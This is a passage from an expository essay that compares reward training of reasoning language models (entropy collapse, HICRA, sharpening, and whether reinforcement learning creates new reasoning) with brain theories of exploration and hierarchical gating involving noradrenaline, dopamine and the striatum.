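| KL-Cov | Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 52.2% |
| Balanced updates (Xu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.1% | 52.4% |
| Extra weight for surprising tokens (Luo and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| Bonus at uncertain positions (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 30.3% | 32.7% |

These are averages over five to seven mathematics tests. The KL-Cov scores come from *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training program verl.

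Some of these gains may have little to do with exploration. The GRPO baseline in Xu and colleagues' row made one update per batch of responses and scored 4.6 percentage points higher than a version that made eight, which scored 45.5%. That difference is twice the gain from balancing the updates, even though entropy still collapsed in the one-update version. The one-update version also had a higher learning rate. In the same study, KL-Cov scored 50.5%, barely above one-update GRPO.

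Luo and colleagues' result is more convincing because their baseline also made one update per batch. The baseline stopped improving on the hardest tests after about 1,000 steps, while their method kept improving until training ended at 5,000. Yang and colleagues' method helped more when the model took the most common of several answers, which raised its score from 35.5% to 41.6%.

In *Long-MDR*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an agent that researches questions on the web. They accept falling entropy as long as reward keeps rising, but treat a sharp drop in entropy while reward levels off as a sign of harmful collapse. Their program then returns to an earlier version of the model and continues training with a larger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. After one such intervention, entropy recovered and validation scores rose above those of the original run. The evidence is thin,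 because there was only one run and the final validation score of 42.3% was measured with up to 75 rounds of tool use, compared with a reported 35.7% at 50 rounds.

### Noradrenaline and random choices

In one theory, noradrenaline does something similar in the brain while a person or animal is acting. The cortex gets this chemical messenger from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005) describes two patterns of activity in these cells. When monkeys do well on a task, the cells fire at a moderate rate, with bursts at important events. When the baseline rate is high and the bursts are weak, the monkeys are easily distracted.

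Aston-Jones and Cohen propose that the first pattern keeps an animal on its current task and the second frees it to try something else. On their account, frontal brain areas track how well the task is paying off. A brief dip in payoff leads the animal to put in more effort, while a long decline raises the baseline, which increases exploration.

Models often represent the randomness of choice as a number that multiplies each option's value before softmax. If two options are worth 0.6 and 0.4, multiplying by 10 gives the better one an 88% chance of being chosen, and multiplying by 2 gives it a 60% chance.

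People explore more when they have more choices left. In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore-Exploit Dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014), people chose between two slot machines after four practice plays. Some games then allowed one free choice and others six. With six choices ahead, people more often tried the machine they knew less about, which is called directed exploration. Their choices also became more random. Both changes make sense because information is worth more when there is time to use it.

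Drug studies don't clearly show that noradrenaline controls the randomness:

- Jepma, te Beek and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of the Noradrenergic System in the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off*, gave people reboxetine, which raises noradrenaline levels, and found no effect on exploration.
- Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Atomoxetine on Random and Directed Exploration in Humans*, used another drug that raises noradrenaline. It reduced random exploration, the opposite of what they had predicted, and left directed exploration unchanged.
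- Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human Complex Exploration Strategies Are Enriched by Noradrenaline-Modulated Heuristics*, gave people propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors. They made fewer choices that ignored value altogether.

The last result fits the theory. The second is hard to reconcile with it unless the drug strengthened the bursts more than the baseline, as Warren and colleagues suggest it may have. Together, the studies make it plausible that noradrenaline affects random choice, but not that more noradrenaline always means more exploration.

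### Dopamine and uncertainty

Humphries, Khamassi and Gurney (2012) propose in *Dopaminergic Control of the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off via the Basal Ganglia* that the background level of dopamine in the striatum sets how random choices are. In their simulations, more dopamine generally made the basal ganglia favour the leading option more strongly. Consistent with this, Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019) report in *Dopamine Blockade Impairs the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-Off in Rats* that blocking dopamine receptors made rats' choices more random without slowing their learning.

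In humans, Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues (2020) got a different result in *Dopaminergic Modulation of the Exploration/Exploitation Trade-Off in Human Decision-Making*. They gave 31 men L-dopa, which the body turns into dopamine, and found that the drug reduced directed exploration rather than randomness. L-dopa acts on the whole brain, so the effect may not have come from the striatum.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether uncertainty attracts people. Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Cortical Substrates for Exploratory Decisions in Humans*, using four slot machines whose payouts drifted over time. Adding a bonus for uncertain machines didn't improve their model of people's choices. Chakroun and colleagues did find such a bonus in a similar task, using a model that accounted for people's habit of repeating their last choice. People usually know most about the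 machine they just played, so this habit can look like a dislike of uncertainty and hide the bonus.

All these experiments involved choices between outward actions. Whether the same signals make people try a new line of thought is an open question.

### When exploration changes, and what changes it

In the brain accounts, exploration changes during behaviour as prospects and uncertainty change. In most language-model training, engineers set the sampling temperature, the clipping limits and any entropy bonus in advance.

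Adaptive methods narrow this gap. Luo and colleagues' threshold and Xu and colleagues' rescaling both respond to the latest batch of responses. Tang and colleagues' trigger is closer to Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory because it also depends on whether reward has stopped improving. But all three respond to averages over many problems and work by changing the weights, so they can't make a finished model explore more when it gets stuck on a particular problem.

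A finished model's randomness varies with context, even at a fixed temperature. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning with Exploration* that entropy tends to be high at pivotal tokens, which determine or connect logical steps. The model can also write that an approach has failed and start another. But it learned during training when to do this, and it has no separate signal like noradrenaline that could make it more exploratory without a change in its text or settings.

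Token entropy also differs from the uncertainty that guides directed exploration. Entropy is high when a model is split evenly between "so" and "thus", even if both words lead to the same answer. If the model almost never draws a diagram, entropy is low at that choice, even if it has had little chance to learn how well diagrams work. Ordinary GRPO doesn't track how often the model has tried each approach, so it can't give a bonus to a rarely tried one. Yang and colleagues' method selects positions to explore by how close the next tokens are in probability, not by how little the model has learned about where they lead.

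## Can reward act on whole plans as well as single steps?

Someone who is stuck on a problem can change one step or switch to a different plan. Random variation in single steps rarely produces a new plan, because many steps have to change together. Hierarchical reinforcement learning adds a second level of choice, where each choice lasts for many steps and reward can strengthen it as a unit. Some neuroscientists think the brain has such levels, built from the same kind of loop that updates a single stripe. An ordinary language model chooses only tokens, although some of those tokens commit it to a plan.

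### Loops that control other loops

In a 2010 experiment by David Badre and colleagues, people saw one of three shapes, at one of three orientations, inside a box of one of two colours. They learned by trial and error which of three buttons to press for each of the 18 combinations. In one set of combinations, the colour determined what mattered:

| Box | What matters | What to ignore | Links to learn |
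|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Shape | Orientation | One button for each of three shapes |
| Blue | Orientation | Shape | One button for each of three orientations |

Someone who discovers this needs to learn only six links and the colour rule. The other set had no such rule, so people had to learn all 18 combinations separately.

Frank and Badre (2012), in *Mechanisms of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Corticostriatal Circuits 1*, simulated the task with two neighbouring frontal regions, each with its own loop through the striatum. When a red box appears, a trained network works like this:

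1. The rear region stores the shape and the orientation in separate stripes, and the front region stores the colour.
2. The stored red activates Go cells in the rear region's loop, which open the output gate for the shape stripe. The orientation stays in memory behind a closed gate.
3. Only the shape reaches the motor loop, which picks a button.

The choice in the front region therefore limits what the rear region can release, which in turn limits what the motor loop can respond to. Reward prediction errors train the gates in every loop, so the network has to learn from reward to store colour in the front region.

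Cutting the connection from the front region to the rear region's output gates made the network worse at the task with the colour rule but did not affect its performance without the rule. Performance also dropped sharply when dopamine could no longer train the gates, even though the network could still learn which button to press. Among 25 networks, those whose gates had learned the colour rule more strongly tended to be more accurate at the end (a correlation of 0.86). However, the researchers built in the two levels and the connection between them, so the network only had to learn what to put at each level.

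Chatham and Badre (2015) explain in *Multiple gates on working memory* why a higher region should act mainly on output gates. The lower region can then store information by its own rules, and the higher region needs to step in only when it has identified a context that matters.

### How good is the evidence for nested loops?

In the 2010 scans, both frontal regions were active early in learning, whether or not there was a colour rule. Activity in the front region later fell if there was no rule to find. People with more early activity there were more likely to discover the rule when there was one, but activity in the rear region didn't predict this.

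Frank and Badre's model reproduces the fall in activity. Without a colour rule, anything the front region stores tends to lead to disappointing results, so its NoGo cells learn to keep the gate shut. But the researchers already knew about the fall when they built the model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. In a companion paper, Badre and Frank estimated which rules each person was considering on each trial and used the estimates to reanalyse the same scans. They found support for a loop between the front region and the striatum that learns such rules, but this was not independent evidence because it came from the same data. The original analysis had also found that the coupling between frontal cortex and striatum was no different when there was a rule to find, which is a difficulty for a theory about how the two interact.

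Looking for a higher-level rule can also hurt performance. Ten people first learned the set with the colour rule. The more they seemed to rely on that rule, the worse they did on the second set, which had no such rule (correlation −0.74). The group was small, and Frank and Badre had to infer from people's choices how much they relied on the rule.

In 2013, Collins and Frank extended the nested loops to rules that people carry from one situation to another. The higher level in their model selects a whole set of links between stimuli and responses, so a learner in a new context can reuse a familiar set without relearning each link. In their experiments, people organized their learning this way without being prompted, which helped when an old set fitted a new context and hurt when it didn't. According to a later paper, *Generalizing to generalize*, it remains unclear how the brain determines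 whether nested or independent rules suit a task.

The nested account originally came with a simple map, in which regions further forward handle more abstract rules. Chatham and Badre describe a chain of four regions, each controlling the one behind it. In support, they cite a study of the brain's wiring which found that a patch of striatum gets its main input from one frontal region, and that any additional input is more likely to come from further forward than from further back.

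But in 2018 Badre and Derek Nee reviewed the evidence and concluded that it doesn't fit a single gradient of abstraction. They proposed several interacting frontal networks, with some hierarchy within and between them. A more recent review, *Cognitive Control*, still describes a front-to-back order but reports only "some evidence" that gating at a particular level involves the matching part of the striatum. The idea that one context can control the use of another is therefore better supported than the proposed anatomical map.

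### Plans inside a stream of tokens

When a language model is trained with GRPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage. The model has one policy, which chooses the next token, and no separate part that chooses plans. But if it writes "let's try a different approach", those words stay in the context and change the probabilities of hundreds of later tokens. Reward that makes the phrase more likely therefore acts on a plan, at least indirectly.

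Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training produces two levels in this way. They divide tokens into planning tokens, which direct the solution, and execution tokens, which are all the others, such as those in calculations. To find the planning tokens, they collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped phrases with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

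In most of the models Wang and colleagues studied, the entropy of execution tokens fell first, as the models quickly became more confident about them. Later, the models used a wider variety of planning phrases while their responses grew longer and more accurate. Stronger models largely skipped the first phase. The researchers conclude that a model first masters routine steps, and that most of the improvement after that comes from better planning.

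The pattern concerns the models' confidence, which isn't the same as their skill. When GPT-4o sorted the models' failures by cause, planning errors fell more than other errors in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors didn't fall at all, which is hard to explain if models master routine steps early on. Wang and colleagues suggest that bad plans may have hidden the improvement in those steps, since a solution with the wrong approach fails even when its calculations are correct.

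The growing variety of planning phrases may be compatible with Yu, Li and Wu's finding that reward training reduces the number of strategies a model uses. Wang and colleagues counted planning phrases across many solutions, while Yu and colleagues counted different valid ways to solve the same problem. A model could learn more ways to say that it is checking or changing course, yet use fewer methods for each problem.

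Wang and colleagues also tested their idea by changing the training. Their method, HICRA (hierarchy-aware credit assignment), alters the advantage A of planning tokens only:

new A = A + 0.2 × |A|

If two of eight responses are correct, HICRA raises the advantage of planning tokens from +0.75 to +0.90 in the correct responses and from −0.25 to −0.20 in the wrong ones. Success therefore earns them more credit and failure costs them less. (This version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.)

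| Starting model | Before reward training | GRPO | HICRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29.4% | 44.6% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4% | 38.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 68.3% | 72.7% | 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.8% | 22.5% | 23.0% |

These are averages over six mathematics tests. HICRA did better than GRPO with all four models, but with Llama it led by only half a point and scored lower on two of the six tests. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, another method, ORZ, which doesn't single out planning tokens, averaged 42.0%, almost the same as HICRA.

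The gains also don't show that HICRA gives credit to *good* plans. If the same planning phrase appears in all eight responses, GRPO's pushes cancel, but HICRA's add up to 2 × 0.90 − 6 × 0.20 = +0.6. HICRA therefore makes planning phrases more common even when they are unrelated to success. That may still be useful, for instance if it leads a model to reconsider its approach more often. It would help to compare this with a bonus for other common phrases.

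Adding an entropy bonus to all tokens, to encourage variety everywhere, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Base longer responses but an average score of only 34.5%, below ordinary GRPO. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the tokens in that group were planning tokens. The rest often reflected choices of wording or calculation that didn't affect the plan.

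Later surveys have adopted the two-phase account without retesting it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) suggests that the distinction between planning and routine steps matters even more for agents, which have to make strategic decisions over long tasks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes related work on other kinds of hierarchy. Tan and colleagues found that a model's early layers tend to explore while its top layers refine, but this happens within the processing of each token rather than over a long plan. The ArCHer method is closer to hierarchical reinforcement learning. It estimates the value of whole utterances in a conversation and uses those estimates to train token choices.

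### A switch that holds a plan

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, added an explicit second level to a small transformer trained on moves rather than language. It learned to predict the next move of expert agents in a grid of 49 squares, eight of them coloured. The agents visited colours in a set order, but the data didn't include their goals or any rewards.

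In the training data, the colours always came in four fixed pairs, and each task had three pairs in a row. The researchers then tested the model on a task with six pairs, in which none of the five transitions between pairs had occurred in training. Visiting the wrong colour ended the attempt, and the only reward was 1 for completing the whole sequence.

When moves were sampled at random from the trained model, about one attempt in a million succeeded. Most batches of 1,000 attempts would therefore contain no success to learn from, and a version of GRPO that compared each attempt with the whole batch failed. The model could reach each colour, but it kept reproducing familiar sequences.

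The researchers' solution was a second network, the metacontroller, which reads the residual stream halfway through the model and changes it. At each time step t, it holds a code z(t), a list of eight numbers that determines the change. It updates the code with

z(t) = β × candidate + (1 − β) × z(t − 1)

where β is a switch between 0 and 1. Suppose one number in the old code is 0.2 and the candidate for it is 0.9. With β at 0.02 the new number is 0.214, so the old plan continues almost unchanged. With β at 0.98 it is 0.886, and a new plan takes over. This is the same formula as for a memory gate with a single slot, except that the slot holds an instruction that affects every move until the switch opens again.

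The metacontroller first learned without reward. The researchers froze the transformer and trained the metacontroller to improve its predictions of the experts' moves. During this training, the part that proposed candidates had access to the whole sequence, including future steps. Afterward, β was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it rose to 1 almost exactly when the expert moved on to a new subgoal.

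The training objective penalized candidates for carrying information, which indirectly favored rare switching, though no part of the objective explicitly required the switch to be all-or-none or rarely open. A candidate that the switch ignores can be pure noise without adding to the penalty, so the metacontroller can keep the penalty low by sending information only when the plan changes. The right pattern appeared only for some strengths of this penalty. When the researchers trained the transformer and the metacontroller together, the switch usually opened once at the start and never again.

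### Reinforcing the plan directly

In the final stage, which they call internal reinforcement learning, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part that had access to future information with a small policy that proposes codes from past information alone. They used reward to train only this policy. They also rounded β to 0 or 1, so the policy had to choose a new code only when the switch opened. Because the policy samples its codes, reward can train the choice of codes directly, as it trains the choice of tokens. For the six-pair task, the policy needs to make about six choices, while the transformer makes all the individual moves.

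They ran the same comparison with a simulated four-legged robot, which had to control eight joints to visit four colours in order. The results were similar in both settings:

| What reward trained | Result within a million attempts |
|---|---|
| Single moves (adapted GRPO) | Failed to learn |
| Codes that last until the switch opens | High success rate |
| A new code at every step | Early successes, but failed to learn from them |
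| Codes from a metacontroller trained together with the base model | Success rate stayed near zero |
| Codes from CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method | Success rate stayed near zero |

The version with a new code at every step had successes early on, so random codes are a good way to explore. But it couldn't learn from these successes, because the reward was still spread over many choices. Longer-lasting codes therefore help with credit assignment as well as exploration. Kobayashi and colleagues also show mathematically that the noise in an ordinary update grows with the number of moves, unlike the noise in an update to a single code.

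The results are strong evidence that reward can act on whole plans inside a network of this kind, but the conditions suited the method well. Every task consisted of clear subgoals, and the demonstrations covered all of them. The metacontroller also needed demonstrations from nearly perfect experts. Individual codes were unreliable. When the researchers inserted a code for "go to blue" partway through the robot's movement, it reached blue 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code.

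Kobayashi and colleagues name reasoning in language models as a promising next step, but they didn't test it. A mathematical argument may not divide into subgoals as neatly as a walk between colours. Reasoning models also usually succeed far more often than one time in a million at the start of training, as DeepSeek's base model did, so GRPO has successes to learn from. A second level would probably help most with problems that a model almost never solves.

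*MetaCtrl* (2026) applies a related design to language models. A frozen language model writes a stretch of reasoning, then a separate controller reads the problem and everything written so far and picks an action to guide the next stretch. Training rewards the controller for correct answers and short reasoning. As in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments, reward acts on a few high-level choices and leaves the language model itself unchanged. But the controller picks from a fixed list of actions and works between stretches of text, so the design doesn't test whether a language model's residual stream already contains plans that a switch could be trained to find.

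## Does reward create new ways of thinking or select among existing ones?

According to the gating theory, the basal ganglia can only let through or hold back the mental steps that the cortex proposes. On this view, reward teaches the basal ganglia which steps to let through, and new ideas have to come from the cortex. Many researchers describe reasoning models in much the same way. They say that training on text supplies the ways of reasoning, and reward makes some of them more likely.

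### Sharpening

The simplest version of this idea is sharpening. It raises the probability of every possible response to a power α greater than 1, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

new p(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p^α

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a question:

| Response | Base model | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 11% |
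| C | 20% | 11% | 2% |

Sharpening never changes how the responses rank by probability, and a response with zero probability stays at zero. It also doesn't use reward. If A is correct, setting α to 4 raises accuracy from 50% to 87%, but if B is correct, accuracy falls from 30% to 11%. Reward training can favour B when B is correct, because a verifier checks the answers. The claim that reward "only selects" can therefore mean either that training strengthens whatever the base model already preferred, or just that it strengthens correct responses that the base model sometimes wrote.

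Lowering a model's temperature also sharpens, but one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start with algebra, which leads to a single continuation, or with a diagram, which leads to three. The algebra solution has a probability of 0.4 and each diagram solution 0.2. With α at 2, sharpening whole solutions gives algebra a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the three diagram solutions a total of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so algebra becomes more likely. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the first choice, where the diagram has a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 against 0.16 for algebra and remains more likely.

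### Do trained models solve anything new?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared reward-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts per problem. On a 2024 competition exam, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

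Falling entropy explains only part of this narrowing. When the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts. By contrast, a distilled model, which is trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, solved considerably more problems than its base model however many attempts both had.

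With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked this by hand on the hardest problems in an easy test and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. By this stricter measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The hand checks covered few problems and the automatic judge makes mistakes, so it isn't clear how much of the base models' lead with many attempts comes from correct answers reached through bad reasoning.

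Wen and colleagues also show how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning even when nobody checks the reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning, it earns a higher advantage on average, so training favours it, just as training made the sign error rarer in the earlier example. Training is still selecting among existing ways of thinking, as long as the base model sometimes reasons soundly.

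The best-known evidence that reward creates new ways of thinking is ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. They trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt. But the individual steps may not have been new, and training may only have made them more likely. Suppose a solution requires ten correct choices in a row, and the base model makes each one 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about 6 times in a million, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises each probability to 95%, the model will succeed about 60% of the time.

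Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, looked for new solutions in 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL. Yang split each model's improvement into gains from finishing before the token limit, from being correct more often after finishing, and from solving problems that the base model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the same quantity for problems that only the base model solved, the third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that the base models did not, but only 3.5% of these cases held up when Yang sampled more responses or read the solutions. At the ProRL model's training limit of about 8,000 tokens, its whole gain on physics came from finishing in time.

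These results make large gains in reach unlikely for models of this kind. But most of the 20 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and all of them were trained from models that could already write long chains of thought, so reward training may have had less to add.

### Similar gains without training

If reward training only sharpens, it should be possible to get the same improvement from the base model by sampling differently. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Calculating the sharpened distribution exactly would require adding up every possible response, so they approximated it:

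1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. A program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old and new versions by their probabilities raised to the power 4, with a correction for how likely the model was to propose each. It always keeps a version that scores higher and sometimes keeps one that scores lower.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model moves on to the next block.

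The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, whole responses sharpened | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

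Sharpening came close to GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, but generated about nine times as many tokens. Its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) report that a refined version narrowly trailed GRPO on mathematics and beat it on GPQA with all three models they tested.

The base models were clearly better than ordinary sampling suggested, but low temperature alone provided about two thirds of the gain on MATH-500. Two methods can also reach similar scores in different ways, so the match in scores doesn't show that reward training works by sharpening.

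### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild trained models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or going back. For each type, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to the residual stream. The base model then wrote the text, and wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's activations determined which vector to add.

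For four models trained by reward alone, this method recovered an average of about 76% of the improvement over the base model, although the program added vectors at only 5 to 12% of tokens. When the types of behaviour were chosen at random, it recovered only 20 to 28% in the two models tested. For four models trained by distillation, the full method recovered only 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, whereas distillation teaches it new ones.

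The contrast is strong evidence that the two kinds of training do different things, though the researchers note that their vectors may capture distillation poorly. The average also obscures a shortfall on MATH-500, where the largest reward-trained model scored 95.8%, its base model 61.1% and the combined system 81.8%. The combined system therefore missed about 40% of the improvement.

### Borrowing a few words

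Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several of these explanations on the same model and hard problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and used 120 problems from four years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Training raised first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The main experiment ran the base model and the trained model side by side. At each step, a program compared the two models' most likely tokens. If they matched, the program sampled the next token from the base model as usual. If they differed, it used the trained model's token, which happened at about 4% of positions.

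| How the text was produced | Correct on the first attempt | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Sharpening at selected positions | 9.8% | none |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Same opening, plus the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

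Every response from the combined system began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to begin with that word alone recovered 35% of the gain, so the base model was already capable of part of the improvement. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points.

Those later replacements don't look like a simple habit. Zhang and colleagues examined successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording, while openings and pauses such as "Wait" made up under 3%. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Replacements helped when they put the right word at the right point, which fits Venhoff and colleagues' account.

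Sharpening whole responses also failed when the researchers ran Karan and Du's method with two sizes of model on two years of the exam. It did worse than ordinary sampling in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth it only matched a base model that always picked its most likely token. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered 18 to 27% of the training gain in three models. The method probably did poorly on the exam because a base model's most likely response to a hard problem is usually wrong. The sampler also worked less well on long responses, and more of them ended without an answer, so a closer approximation of the sharpened distribution might do somewhat better.

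The result is strong evidence against sharpening in the narrow sense, at least on hard problems, but weaker evidence about how much the model learned. The trained model read the whole text at every step, so the 4% measures how many words it changed, not how much it had to know to choose them. Each borrowed word also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards, and responses became almost twice as long. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues tested the opening word and the fixed rules on just one of them.

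### New combinations of old steps

Researchers can know which methods a model had before reward training if they teach it those methods. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) did this with arithmetic in scrambled symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of operations. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Three versions of a small model learned from worked examples, one from examples solved forwards, one from examples solved backwards, and one from a random mix of the two. All three got about 80% of short problems right.

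After GRPO on longer problems, the version with only the forward method stalled at about 60%, and the version with only the backward method at about 50%. The version with both reached at least 95% because it learned which method suited which problem. No new method appeared, but reward also made the model more accurate at methods it already used, provided the training problems were harder than the original examples.

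It is less clear whether reward can teach a model to combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 (3 × 5 + 7). After training, models could handle more numbers than before and arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. But *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately nearly always failed when a problem required both, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that required a new strategy.

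The kind of reward may explain some of the disagreement. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a base model stayed at about 10% on a reasoning task when only the final answer earned a reward. With growing rewards for each correct step, it passed 90% and found valid solutions that differed from the reference ones. Someone has to know the useful steps in advance to set these rewards, but the experiment shows that a model can fail to find new combinations simply because it gets no reward for intermediate steps.

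### How much can a reward teach?

One argument for the importance of text training is that it conveys far more information than reward does, even if a company uses as much computation for reward as for text. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/4, seeing that token conveys 2 bits, so 10,000 such tokens convey 20,000 bits. A verifier that returns "right" or "wrong" conveys at most 1 bit about a response of the same length.

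The same imbalance appears in how much each stage raises the probability of a correct solution. If tokens were picked at random from 130,000 possibilities, the probability of writing one particular 100-token solution would be about 1,700 bits short of certainty, where each bit is a doubling of the probability. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is only about 10 bits short. Reward training that raises its success rate to 90% supplies nearly all of those 10 bits, but text training supplied most of the rest.

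A few bits can still matter more than all the others. Much of the information in text is facts and phrasing that help with a handful of questions, while a rule about when to check a result takes few bits to state and helps with nearly every problem. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the word "Alright" recovered a third of the gain, though it conveys at most 17 bits. Raising a model's success rate from 0.1% to 90% also makes it useful in a way it wasn't before.

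The argument also doesn't limit how much reward can teach in total. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. But it had a richer signal than wins and losses, because it also learned to imitate the results of a search at every move.

In 2026, AI models produced new results on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, including the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture. These results show that such models can do more than repeat reasoning from their training text, and they make it risky to generalize from experiments on small models. But they are weak evidence about which stage of training was responsible, because a new proof can be a new arrangement of familiar steps, and base models can produce new arrangements too. A direct test would give the base model a very large number of attempts at the same problem. This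 test might still be inconclusive, because a long proof can be too unlikely to appear in any practical number of attempts even when each step is well within the base model's ability.

### A separate selector or a changed generator

In the gating theory, the cortex proposes thoughts and the striatum selects among them. If the striatum learns to hold back the idea of drawing a diagram, the cortex can still propose it, and the striatum may let it through in another context or when dopamine is higher. A policy gradient makes diagrams less likely by changing the weights of the network that proposes them. Developers can save the base model, but the trained model has no access to it.

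Karan and Du's sampler is closer to the striatum in this respect than reward training is. A fixed generator proposes text and a separate rule accepts or rejects it, although no part of the rule comes from reward. Zhang and colleagues' combined system falls in between, because the base model writes most of the text but the trained model adds words of its own instead of just approving or blocking. With 256 attempts, this system solved 67.5% of the exam problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. It also kept more variety than the trained model, with 9.7 different openings in 16 responses against 3.2, though the base model had 15.6. Keeping the generator intact may therefore preserve useful options, but Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the extra variety caused the higher score.

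A separate selector can't improve the proposals it chooses from. A policy gradient can make each step more reliable, as it did in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiment. It also changes what the model tries next, so later rounds of training can reward responses that the base model would almost never have written. Repeated selection can therefore take a model well beyond what selecting once from the base model's responses would achieve.

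The brain probably does not completely separate generating mental steps from selecting them. Dopamine also acts directly on the prefrontal cortex, and connections within the cortex change with practice. If the striatum often lets a mental step through, the cortex may come to propose it more easily, so selection may gradually change what the cortex generates.

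## Where does the reward for thinking come from?

When a company trains a reasoning model, a verifier outside the model usually decides which answers are right. The brain has no such verifier, so it has to turn outside events such as food and pain into a teaching signal itself. Most thoughts lead to neither food nor pain. Someone who works out why a friend was upset, for example, gets no score for the explanation. If reward trains thoughts, the brain must generate much of that reward itself.

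### How a brain could reward its own thoughts

People can learn from outcomes that are valuable only because they count as success. In a 2022 imaging study, Samuel McDougle and colleagues used unfamiliar pictures to tell people that they had reached a goal. People learned from the pictures much as they learn from ordinary rewards, and the brain's reward circuits responded to them. What counts as a reward can therefore depend on what a person is trying to do. But the study involved outward choices, so it doesn't show that solving a problem in one's head has the same effect.

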